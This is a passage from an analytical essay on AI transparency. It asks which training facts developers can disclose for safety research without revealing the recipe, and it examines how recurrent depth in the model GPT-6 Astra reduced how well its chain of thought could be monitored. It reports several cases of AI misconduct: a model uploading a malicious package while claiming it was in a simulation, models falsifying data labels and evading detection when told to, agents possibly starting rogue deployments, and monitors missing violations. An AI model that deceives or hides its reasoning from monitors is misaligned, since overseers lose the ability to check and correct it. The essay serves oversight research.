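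### Separating safety facts from the recipe

If researchers needed the whole recipe to answer such questions, a developer could not help them without creating something that a rival would want to steal. But most of the questions concern only a few facts about the training. The table sorts these roughly by how useful they are to each side:

| Fact about the training | Use to a safety researcher | Use to a rival |
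|---|---|---|
| Whether the reward depended on the chain of thought | High, because it affects how far to trust the text | Low |
| Known failures of the model | High, because they suggest what to test | Low, unless the developer explains its fixes |
| What the developer rewarded | High, because it suggests which habits the model learned | High if the idea is new, low if it is widely known |
| How much training took place | Usually low, but sometimes decisive | Medium, as a guide to how much to spend |
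| Training data | Medium, because it helps explain what the model knows | High |
| Algorithm and settings | Usually low | High |

A company can say whether its graders saw the chain of thought without helping anyone build a reasoning model. It can also describe failures in detail. After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, Anthropic reported that the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The report gives researchers a reason to test whether models misread such evidence, while revealing almost nothing to rivals about how Anthropic trains its models.

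The hardest fact to classify as either safety information or part of the recipe is what the developer rewarded. DeepSeek's statement that it had mostly rewarded R1 for correct final answers helped Chua and Evans propose why the model was more candid. If OpenAI had said the same about o1 in September 2024, rivals could have skipped their experiments with rewarding each step of the reasoning. Nearly two years later the idea was common knowledge, and a company gave little away by repeating it. Safety facts are therefore easiest to separate from the recipe when the method is already familiar, and hardest when the method's new feature is also what makes the system harder to oversee, because a warning about the problem would then reveal the feature.

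A developer can convey scale by publishing a comparison instead of a number. OpenAI ran experiments in which it deliberately rewarded the chain of thought, and reported that in all but one of them this pressure affected more samples than it did in training any of its released models. Outsiders could use the experiments as a guide without knowing the size of the experimental runs or of those for released models. But the experiments tested only some properties of the reasoning, and the reviewer wanted new ones to test whether a model stops mentioning misaligned goals.

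The reviewer also asked for a number that would measure the pressure directly:

pressure = (average difference between scores given with and without sight of the chain of thought) / (standard deviation of the reward during training)

If rewards had a standard deviation of 2 points and seeing the chain of thought changed the average score by 0.02 points, that change would be 0.01 standard deviations. A rival could do little with this figure.

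Some checks would let an outsider confirm a company's statement without learning the algorithm. Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic could have read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received. If 8% of samples contained the chain of thought, the chance of missing all of them would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. But 100 samples would have had only about a 1% chance of including an error that affects one sample in 10,000. Redwood Research also suggests changing only the chain of thought and seeing whether the reward changes. It proposed these checks for the company's own staff, but an auditor could run them on the company's machines and take away only the result, though the auditor would still see some of the training tasks.

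Public documents contain much less than this approach would allow. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says that the training data came from the public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers, and that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. That description would fit almost any reasoning model. Developers could also say more about their tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends more detailed reporting of tests for chemical and biological dangers, so that a wider range of experts can suggest improvements. It uses STREAM, a reporting standard that lists the information outside reviewers need. A company can meet such a standard without saying how it trained the model, although it may have to keep dangerous test questions private.

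### The dispute over Kokotajlo's proposal

Kokotajlo's compromise also keeps the recipe secret. Even so, a commenter under *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that its measures, such as monitored access for 10,000 outside researchers, would leak enough to greatly speed up other developers. The commenter argued that the scores and employees' public remarks would point rivals towards the right research and help them raise very large investments, and that access to the model would allow distillation.

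Kokotajlo's point about foreign spying doesn't resolve this for American rivals. The commenter did not expect them to spy on one another as effectively as foreign spies would, so they might still learn a lot from disclosure. The commenter suggested that the crux might be the size of the speed-up.

The quick Chinese imitations of o1 give the objection some support, although nobody knows how much of their speed was due to OpenAI's hint. OpenAI was also selling a product, which showed rivals and their investors that the method could make money. A published internal score might be less convincing evidence of that.

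One reply argued that the objection explains why a company wouldn't volunteer this information, but that a rule for all companies would have different effects. The main question would then be whether American companies spend more on safety when their American rivals are further behind. It added that people in the industry and investors already know roughly what is happening, but that everyone else can dismiss the news as hype if it doesn't come from a credible source.

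A later comment listed some further considerations on both sides:

- More sharing could speed up the whole field, but it could also reduce investment by making secret algorithms less valuable.
- It would be better if information flowed from reckless companies to careful ones. If companies that protect their secrets well also tend to spend more on safety, a transparency rule would take most from the careful ones.
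- Public pressure would probably increase spending on safety, but there was a 2% to 20% chance that it would reduce it by drawing attention to public relations, legal or economic questions.

The commenter did not find these considerations very strong, and leaned towards the view that more transparency would increase safety spending.

The commenters also discussed misuse by the 10,000 researchers. One considered it a discouraging precedent that companies had refused to give academics models without safeguards. Others replied that a company could monitor the researchers automatically, and that limiting access to 10,000 people removes much of the danger. The sceptic then agreed that good monitoring was possible, especially if each researcher could generate only a small amount of text and people audited about 0.1% of the transcripts with AI help.

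Auditing transcripts would work better against obvious misuse than against distillation. The s1 project needed only 1,000 examples of a stronger model's reasoning. If a researcher collected that many for a rival, an audit of 0.1% of transcripts would have a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But that transcript might look like ordinary research into how the model reasons. Such small leaks are hard to prevent, though they would not reveal the training method.

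### What companies already tell selected groups

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast they were progressing. That is much more than the public gets, but these categories concern the models and their use rather than the methods used to make them.

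OpenAI says it has given outside testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and selected results from its own tests. It also says several organisations could read the chain of thought directly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on paper, expecting companies that sign it to give evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with information about its specifications and training data.

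Outsiders can also work alongside a company's staff. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models do the right thing just to earn a reward. Six of the eight authors work at Apollo Research and the other two at OpenAI, which published a summary on its website.

Telling more people increases the risk of leaks. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023) that a developer can publish withheld information later but can't withdraw it once it is published. This is a good reason to start with a small group, though delay also does permanent harm if researchers miss a failure before the company uses the system widely.

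The added risk depends on the size of the group. The commenter who wanted better access for studying models argued that total risk need not increase much if there are about a fifth as many outsiders with access as employees with access. By the same reasoning, telling a dozen reviewers about a recipe adds little to the danger that employees will take it to their next employer. Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers would probably outnumber the employees who know the recipe. A company could sensibly give a group of that size access to the model but not the recipe, because it can cut off access after a leak but can't make people forget what they have learned.

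### Confidentiality and criticism

Reviewers who are given a company's secrets usually accept its conditions. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results. Lucas Sato said that METR had removed details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report from its GPT-5 evaluation. He said the removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered OpenAI's review reasonable for a publication that was not meant as formal oversight.

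The published results suggest that confidentiality doesn't prevent serious criticism. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four-company assessment found that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. After reading Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had no complaint about how the company presented the evidence but asked for better surveys of how employees use AI (*Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, 2026).

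METR does not accept payment for assessing risks, but according to its *Featured Research* page, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided it with access to models and tokens for using them. Companies can stop providing these, so even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to avoid unnecessary conflict with them.

Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* disagreed about whether evaluators should tell the public what access they have. One who seemed to work at METR said that the organisation had made no public statement about its access beyond the models in its published evaluations, and didn't remember the exact policy on what staff could share. Some commenters saw good reasons for keeping quiet, because special access makes an organisation a target for hackers and other groups might pester the company for the same treatment. Others thought it would be clearly very bad if evaluators had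 barred themselves from complaining in public about missing access. The objectors seem to be right, at least about the level of access, because an outsider who doesn't know what an evaluator could see can't tell whether a favourable verdict means that the evaluator looked and found nothing, or couldn't look.

### Who belongs to the group

*Model access for third-parties* lists more than a dozen kinds of outsiders who might deserve access, including evaluators, academic laboratories, grantmakers and people working on defences against cyberattacks, but says that three to five organisations might account for most of the benefit. When Anthropic first shared Mythos with selected outsiders in Project Glasswing, it chose organisations responsible for critical software and infrastructure, so a safety group would have been left out even if its security was excellent.

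A developer may choose reviewers who are convenient rather than representative. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay predicted that any such programme would create a self-selected elite that picks successors who agree with it on disputed ethical questions. Transformer's criticism that many safety researchers share funders and friends makes this worry more plausible. Governments could choose the reviewers instead, but they might exclude foreigners or people who want to slow the industry down.

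Safety researchers who work for competitors are harder to inform safely. *Model access for third-parties* leaves the staff of trailing companies off the list because sharing with them raises separate problems. But the commenter who distinguished use from study expects most good safety researchers to be outside the leading company when their work matters most, and some of them will work for its rivals. Telling these researchers about a method amounts to telling a competitor, unless their employers agree to keep them away from colleagues who train models. The commenter also warns that the leading company might restrict its best models to a small part of its own staff, in which case many of its safety researchers would need to be informed too.

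### Findings that others can't check

When researchers disagreed about how honestly R1 describes its reasoning, anyone could rerun the tests, which isn't possible when the evidence is secret. In its review of OpenAI's investigation, Redwood Research wrote that the verdict depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. A reader who assumes the best about what OpenAI left out will find its conclusion very reasonable, while one who relies only on the published evidence will find it somewhat weaker. The reviewer wrote that it would not convince anyone who suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

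The review made more information public. At first, the reviewer struggled to assess OpenAI's main claims because the draft lacked crucial facts. OpenAI then added answers to all of the most important questions before publication. A few well-informed readers can therefore help others by identifying which facts matter and asking for them. However, the scale of the training remained secret, and only OpenAI could decide whether to disclose it.

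Sending the same evidence to two groups that don't consult each other would give the public a partial substitute for replication. If the groups disagreed, people would at least learn that the evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. But a company that chose both groups could pick two that it expected to agree.

### When safety research improves capabilities

Researchers who learn about a new training method may also find ways to make it work better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as an attempt to make AI systems follow people's wishes, and it then made chatbots far more useful and profitable. Work on reward hacking could also make models more useful, including a rival's, because a model that can no longer cheat on its training tasks has to learn to solve them.

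*Model access for third-parties* recommends that outsiders who find a model poor at their kind of work, such as policy or conceptual research, build tests and training tasks that companies can use to improve it. The improved models might help with safety research, but they would also be better at similar work for everyone else.

A safety finding can also reveal a secret method. If researchers discover that a certain reward teaches a model to deceive, they can hardly publish a useful explanation without saying what the reward was. They could publish only the failure and a test for it. That would be enough for evaluators, but other developers would not learn how to avoid the mistake. Careless developers would lose the most, because they are the least likely to discover the cause themselves.

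Some safety improvements are riskier to disclose than others. A method for detecting deception in a finished model does little to help anyone train a better one, whereas a more reliable reward helps directly. Selected researchers could agree in advance to publish the first kind of improvement freely and discuss the second kind with people who don't work for the developer.

### Models that stay inside the company

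*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. More than two dozen sources described debates about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. *Model access for third-parties* had already ranked non-release as the most serious threat to outsiders' access. It gave perhaps a 10% chance that the models of summer 2026 would be the last generation on general sale.

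Keeping a model internal would make its training method easier to hide, but would leave outside safety researchers with much less to study. Older models might be poor substitutes for one trained in a new way. The few people with access to the internal model would be the only independent check on it, so their freedom to publish would matter more than it does now. Employees would still use the model, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

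One idea is to keep the best models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Mathematicians can check an unreleased model's proof even if its developer keeps everything else secret. But a safety researcher can't learn from the proof alone what the developer rewarded in training, or how the model behaves on other tasks.

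## A method that weakens oversight: recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and DeepSeek each decided how much to tell the public about o1 and R1, but information about GPT-6 Astra leaked first. On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released the model, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved its performance but would make its thinking, and that of models like it, less visible. Researchers call the technique recurrent depth, and call a model that uses it a looped transformer. It is more a network design than a training procedure, but a developer that adopts it must still decide how much to disclose.

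### How recurrent depth works

A language model processes text in layers, each of which takes in a long list of numbers and passes a changed list to the next. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a token. The number of layers, called the depth, limits how much the model can work out before it writes a token. Reasoning models get past this limit by writing intermediate results in a chain of thought and reading them back, so people can read part of the model's reasoning.

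A looped model sends the numbers through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Suppose a block of four layers, F, runs eight times for each token, starting from the numbers h₀:

h₁ = F(h₀), h₂ = F(h₁), …, h₈ = F(h₇)

The calculation is as deep as in a 32-layer model, although the developer stores the weights of only four layers. Only h₈ becomes a token, so nobody reading the model's text can see h₁ to h₇.

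A method for finding square roots shows why repeating one step can help, and why it eventually stops helping. To find the square root of 2, the method averages a guess with 2 divided by that guess, then uses the result as the next guess. With a first guess of 1, the first run gives 1.5, the second 1.4167 and the third 1.41422. Five more runs change the result very little.

Geiping and colleagues published an open version in February 2025. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens, without any special examples of reasoning. Its results on reasoning tests improved with more loops, sometimes dramatically, until it was doing as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay written the day after the leak, Huginn used 32 loops on average in training and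 could run 64 afterwards. Geiping and colleagues saw an advantage in loops capturing reasoning that is hard to put into words, but this is a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its words.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

According to Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the claim that Astra uses recurrent depth comes from an anonymous source with knowledge of its development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied publicly that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked OpenAI for details, the company referred him to Pachocki's statement.

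Other accounts of OpenAI's position differ. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the company disputes The Information's article. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, wrote that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would confirm that Astra uses recurrent depth, but the claim doesn't appear in the statements he quotes. Pachocki promised to share more about Astra's architecture later.

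| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An unnamed source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible | The Information's report; Kahn also attributes it to OpenAI researchers |
| Astra is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4 | Pachocki's public statement |
| Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessors' | OpenAI's own tests |
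| Astra uses three or four loops | A guess in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* |

OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's depth, so Pachocki's ratio doesn't give a number of layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* supposes, for illustration, that GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra has 180. On those figures, Astra would be no deeper than an ordinary model built with 180 separate layers, which nobody would have protested.

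### Astra's reduced monitorability

OpenAI disclosed the decline when it released the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control its contents. It sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

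OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease "substantial" and describes the tests. A second model reads Astra's chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The score depends on how often this monitor correctly detects the behavior and how often it correctly rules it out. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of chain of thought, though the gap narrowed as the text got longer. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. A monitor given only the model's actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor, but one given everything generally did worse.

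Astra can also do much more without any chain of thought. OpenAI cites UK AISI tests suggesting that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", which he found extremely concerning.

Extra loops could produce all of these changes, but so could better pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the release, gives three causes and does not mention recurrent depth:

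- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes them more capable without written reasoning.

In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain why Astra has more control over its chain of thought. It does not make the same claim there about why Astra's chains of thought are shorter or why it can do more without them. The cleanest test would compare Astra with a model trained in the same way but without loops, and only OpenAI could afford to train such a model.

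Pachocki has reasons to want to preserve monitoring. Gizmodo points out that he co-authored a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile". In *An Alien Mind*, he writes that OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought mainly to preserve monitoring and secondarily to prevent distillation. This makes it less likely that OpenAI adopted looping without considering the harm to monitoring, but outsiders can't tell from it how large the company judged that harm to be.

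### How deep is too deep?

The first reactions came before Pachocki's statement and assumed the worst. Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who now runs a safety standards nonprofit, thought OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the move was "potentially reckless" because investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the nonprofit Nightingale, told Axios that the lack of insight into models' reasoning mattered more than the attack.

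Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explanations of language models, was much less alarmed. He argued that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought. A model that does more work before each token may need to write fewer reasoning tokens, but making an ordinary model bigger would have the same effect.

This is a good answer to the charge that looping is uniquely dangerous at a given depth, but a looped model's depth is easier to increase. Adding real layers makes pretraining slower and more expensive, whereas Huginn could run more loops after training than it usually had during it. Greenblatt welcomed Pachocki's figure but noted that it would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for the time being. He wanted to know three things:

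1. Could OpenAI run Astra at much greater depth, and get better results, with little or no extra training?
2. Is Astra's ability to reason without writing a larger jump than the earlier trend would predict?
3. Does the design make it natural to increase depth greatly in the next model?

The published research on the third question is mixed. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-written summary of papers, most of which the human author had not read. According to the summary, loop counts have fallen as models have grown, from an average of 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters. A few loops may therefore be the economical choice. If so, competition would not push companies towards hundreds of loops. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for models of Astra's size.

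Researchers also disagree about what counts as too deep. Fabien Roger proposed treating a model as reasoning mainly in text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in sequence without passing through readable words. He put GPT-3 at about 400 operations per token, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and stay within the limit. Geoffrey Irving thinks such limits are far too generous. Experts in the theory of computation told him that a limit on depth rules out little unless it is very low.

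Even doubling the depth might matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open-weight models in which having 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks a model could do without a chain of thought. If loops worked as well as layers, doubling the depth would make those tasks about six times as long (2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2). This is probably an overestimate, because loops should help less than new layers, the experiments had several confounding factors, and Pachocki's comparison is with GPT-4, not with the model Astra replaced.

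### When the design itself spreads

R1 spread an ability to other developers, but recurrent depth could also spread a weakness, because each company that adopts it and increases the depth makes its own models harder to monitor. Several experts told Kahn that they worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, compares the situation to an arms race in which each side builds more because it fears falling behind. In the waiting-time model, this harm belongs in K, the damage that continues after the secret would have come out anyway, because rivals that have rebuilt their models around hidden reasoning won't easily go back.

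OpenAI could not have kept the basic idea secret. Academics had studied looped transformers since 2023, Huginn had been public for 19 months, and the publicly documented model Nanbeige 4.2 already ran its 22 layers twice. OpenAI could hide only whether it used looping, on what scale, and how it had made it work. The leak revealed the most useful thing a rival could learn, which was that a leading company thought looping was worth the trouble.

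The gain from recurrent depth is attractive but not enormous. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a paper in which running a block twice was about equivalent to having 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion and need less memory.

Others have since published looped designs. Eleven days after the leak, *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) described a more radical one that carries hidden numbers from each token to the next, so the unbroken chain of computation grows with the text. With 32 layers in the recurrent part, the chain would be 32,000 layers long after 1,000 tokens, whereas Huginn's loops start afresh at every token. Zhang says the design has yet to be shown to improve reasoning. On 20 November, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling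 2 Mini* (2026) announced a looped model small enough for a laptop, which runs its middle layers three times per token.

Neither case proves that the leak changed anyone's plans. Eleven days is very little time to design a new architecture, and Thinking Machines Lab may have started months earlier. Inkling 2 Mini also shows that the spread of a method can help oversight, because the company released the model's weights and published its own study of how well people can monitor looped models. Outsiders now have a recent looped model to examine, which OpenAI has not given them.

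### Access to Astra's reasoning

Outsiders who tested Astra itself worked under tighter limits. The system card reports that Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version and could read its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5 and couldn't tell how that awareness had changed from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. It could still compare the two models' behavior. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36%.

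A later UK AISI result makes independent work on Astra's reasoning look more urgent. In a simulation, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI did not say how many records the comparison included or why the monitor did worse with the chain of thought, so the size of the effect is uncertain. OpenAI had also temporarily asked UK AISI to process the raw reasoning only with OpenAI's models. UK AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warned that models from one family may share blind spots.

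### Disclosing the use but not the recipe

OpenAI could have announced that Astra loops its layers, how many times it does so, and how this affects monitoring, while keeping the details of training secret. That would probably give safety researchers most of the benefit. They could choose open models with a similar number of loops as stand-ins, and they would know to test what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI could answer Greenblatt's questions about what the model can do and how far its depth could increase without revealing how to train it.

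The recipe also seems to be the part most worth protecting from rivals. In one study cited in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, ordinary looped models with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. A company that has learned to reliably train a much larger one knows something its competitors would have to work out. Safety facts are unusually easy to separate from the recipe because the idea of recurrent depth is already public.

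On the other hand, the fact that GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth was itself the valuable secret. Rivals already had Huginn's published design, and an official announcement would have given them and their investors a better reason to try it than any academic paper. If the main danger is that others copy the design, a company could do most of the damage just by saying that it uses the design, without giving technical details.

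Partial disclosure may also reassure people without informing them. Pachocki's ratio calmed some critics within hours, but they can't check it or tell from it whether the dial exists. A small open model may be a poor stand-in if OpenAI trained Astra to use its loops differently. To answer Greenblatt's first question, somebody has to run Astra with more loops and measure the result.

I find the case for disclosing the use stronger once it has leaked.

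The leak weakened the objection about copying, since rivals had already heard the news, though not how far OpenAI had gone. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". A stated number of layers would serve that aim better than a ratio, because other companies can't adopt "twice GPT-4" as a common limit without knowing how deep GPT-4 was.

An auditor could check such a limit on OpenAI's machines, and test the model with more loops, without the recipe leaving the company. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had announced it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. They can answer Greenblatt's questions only if OpenAI lets them change the number of loops and publish what they find.
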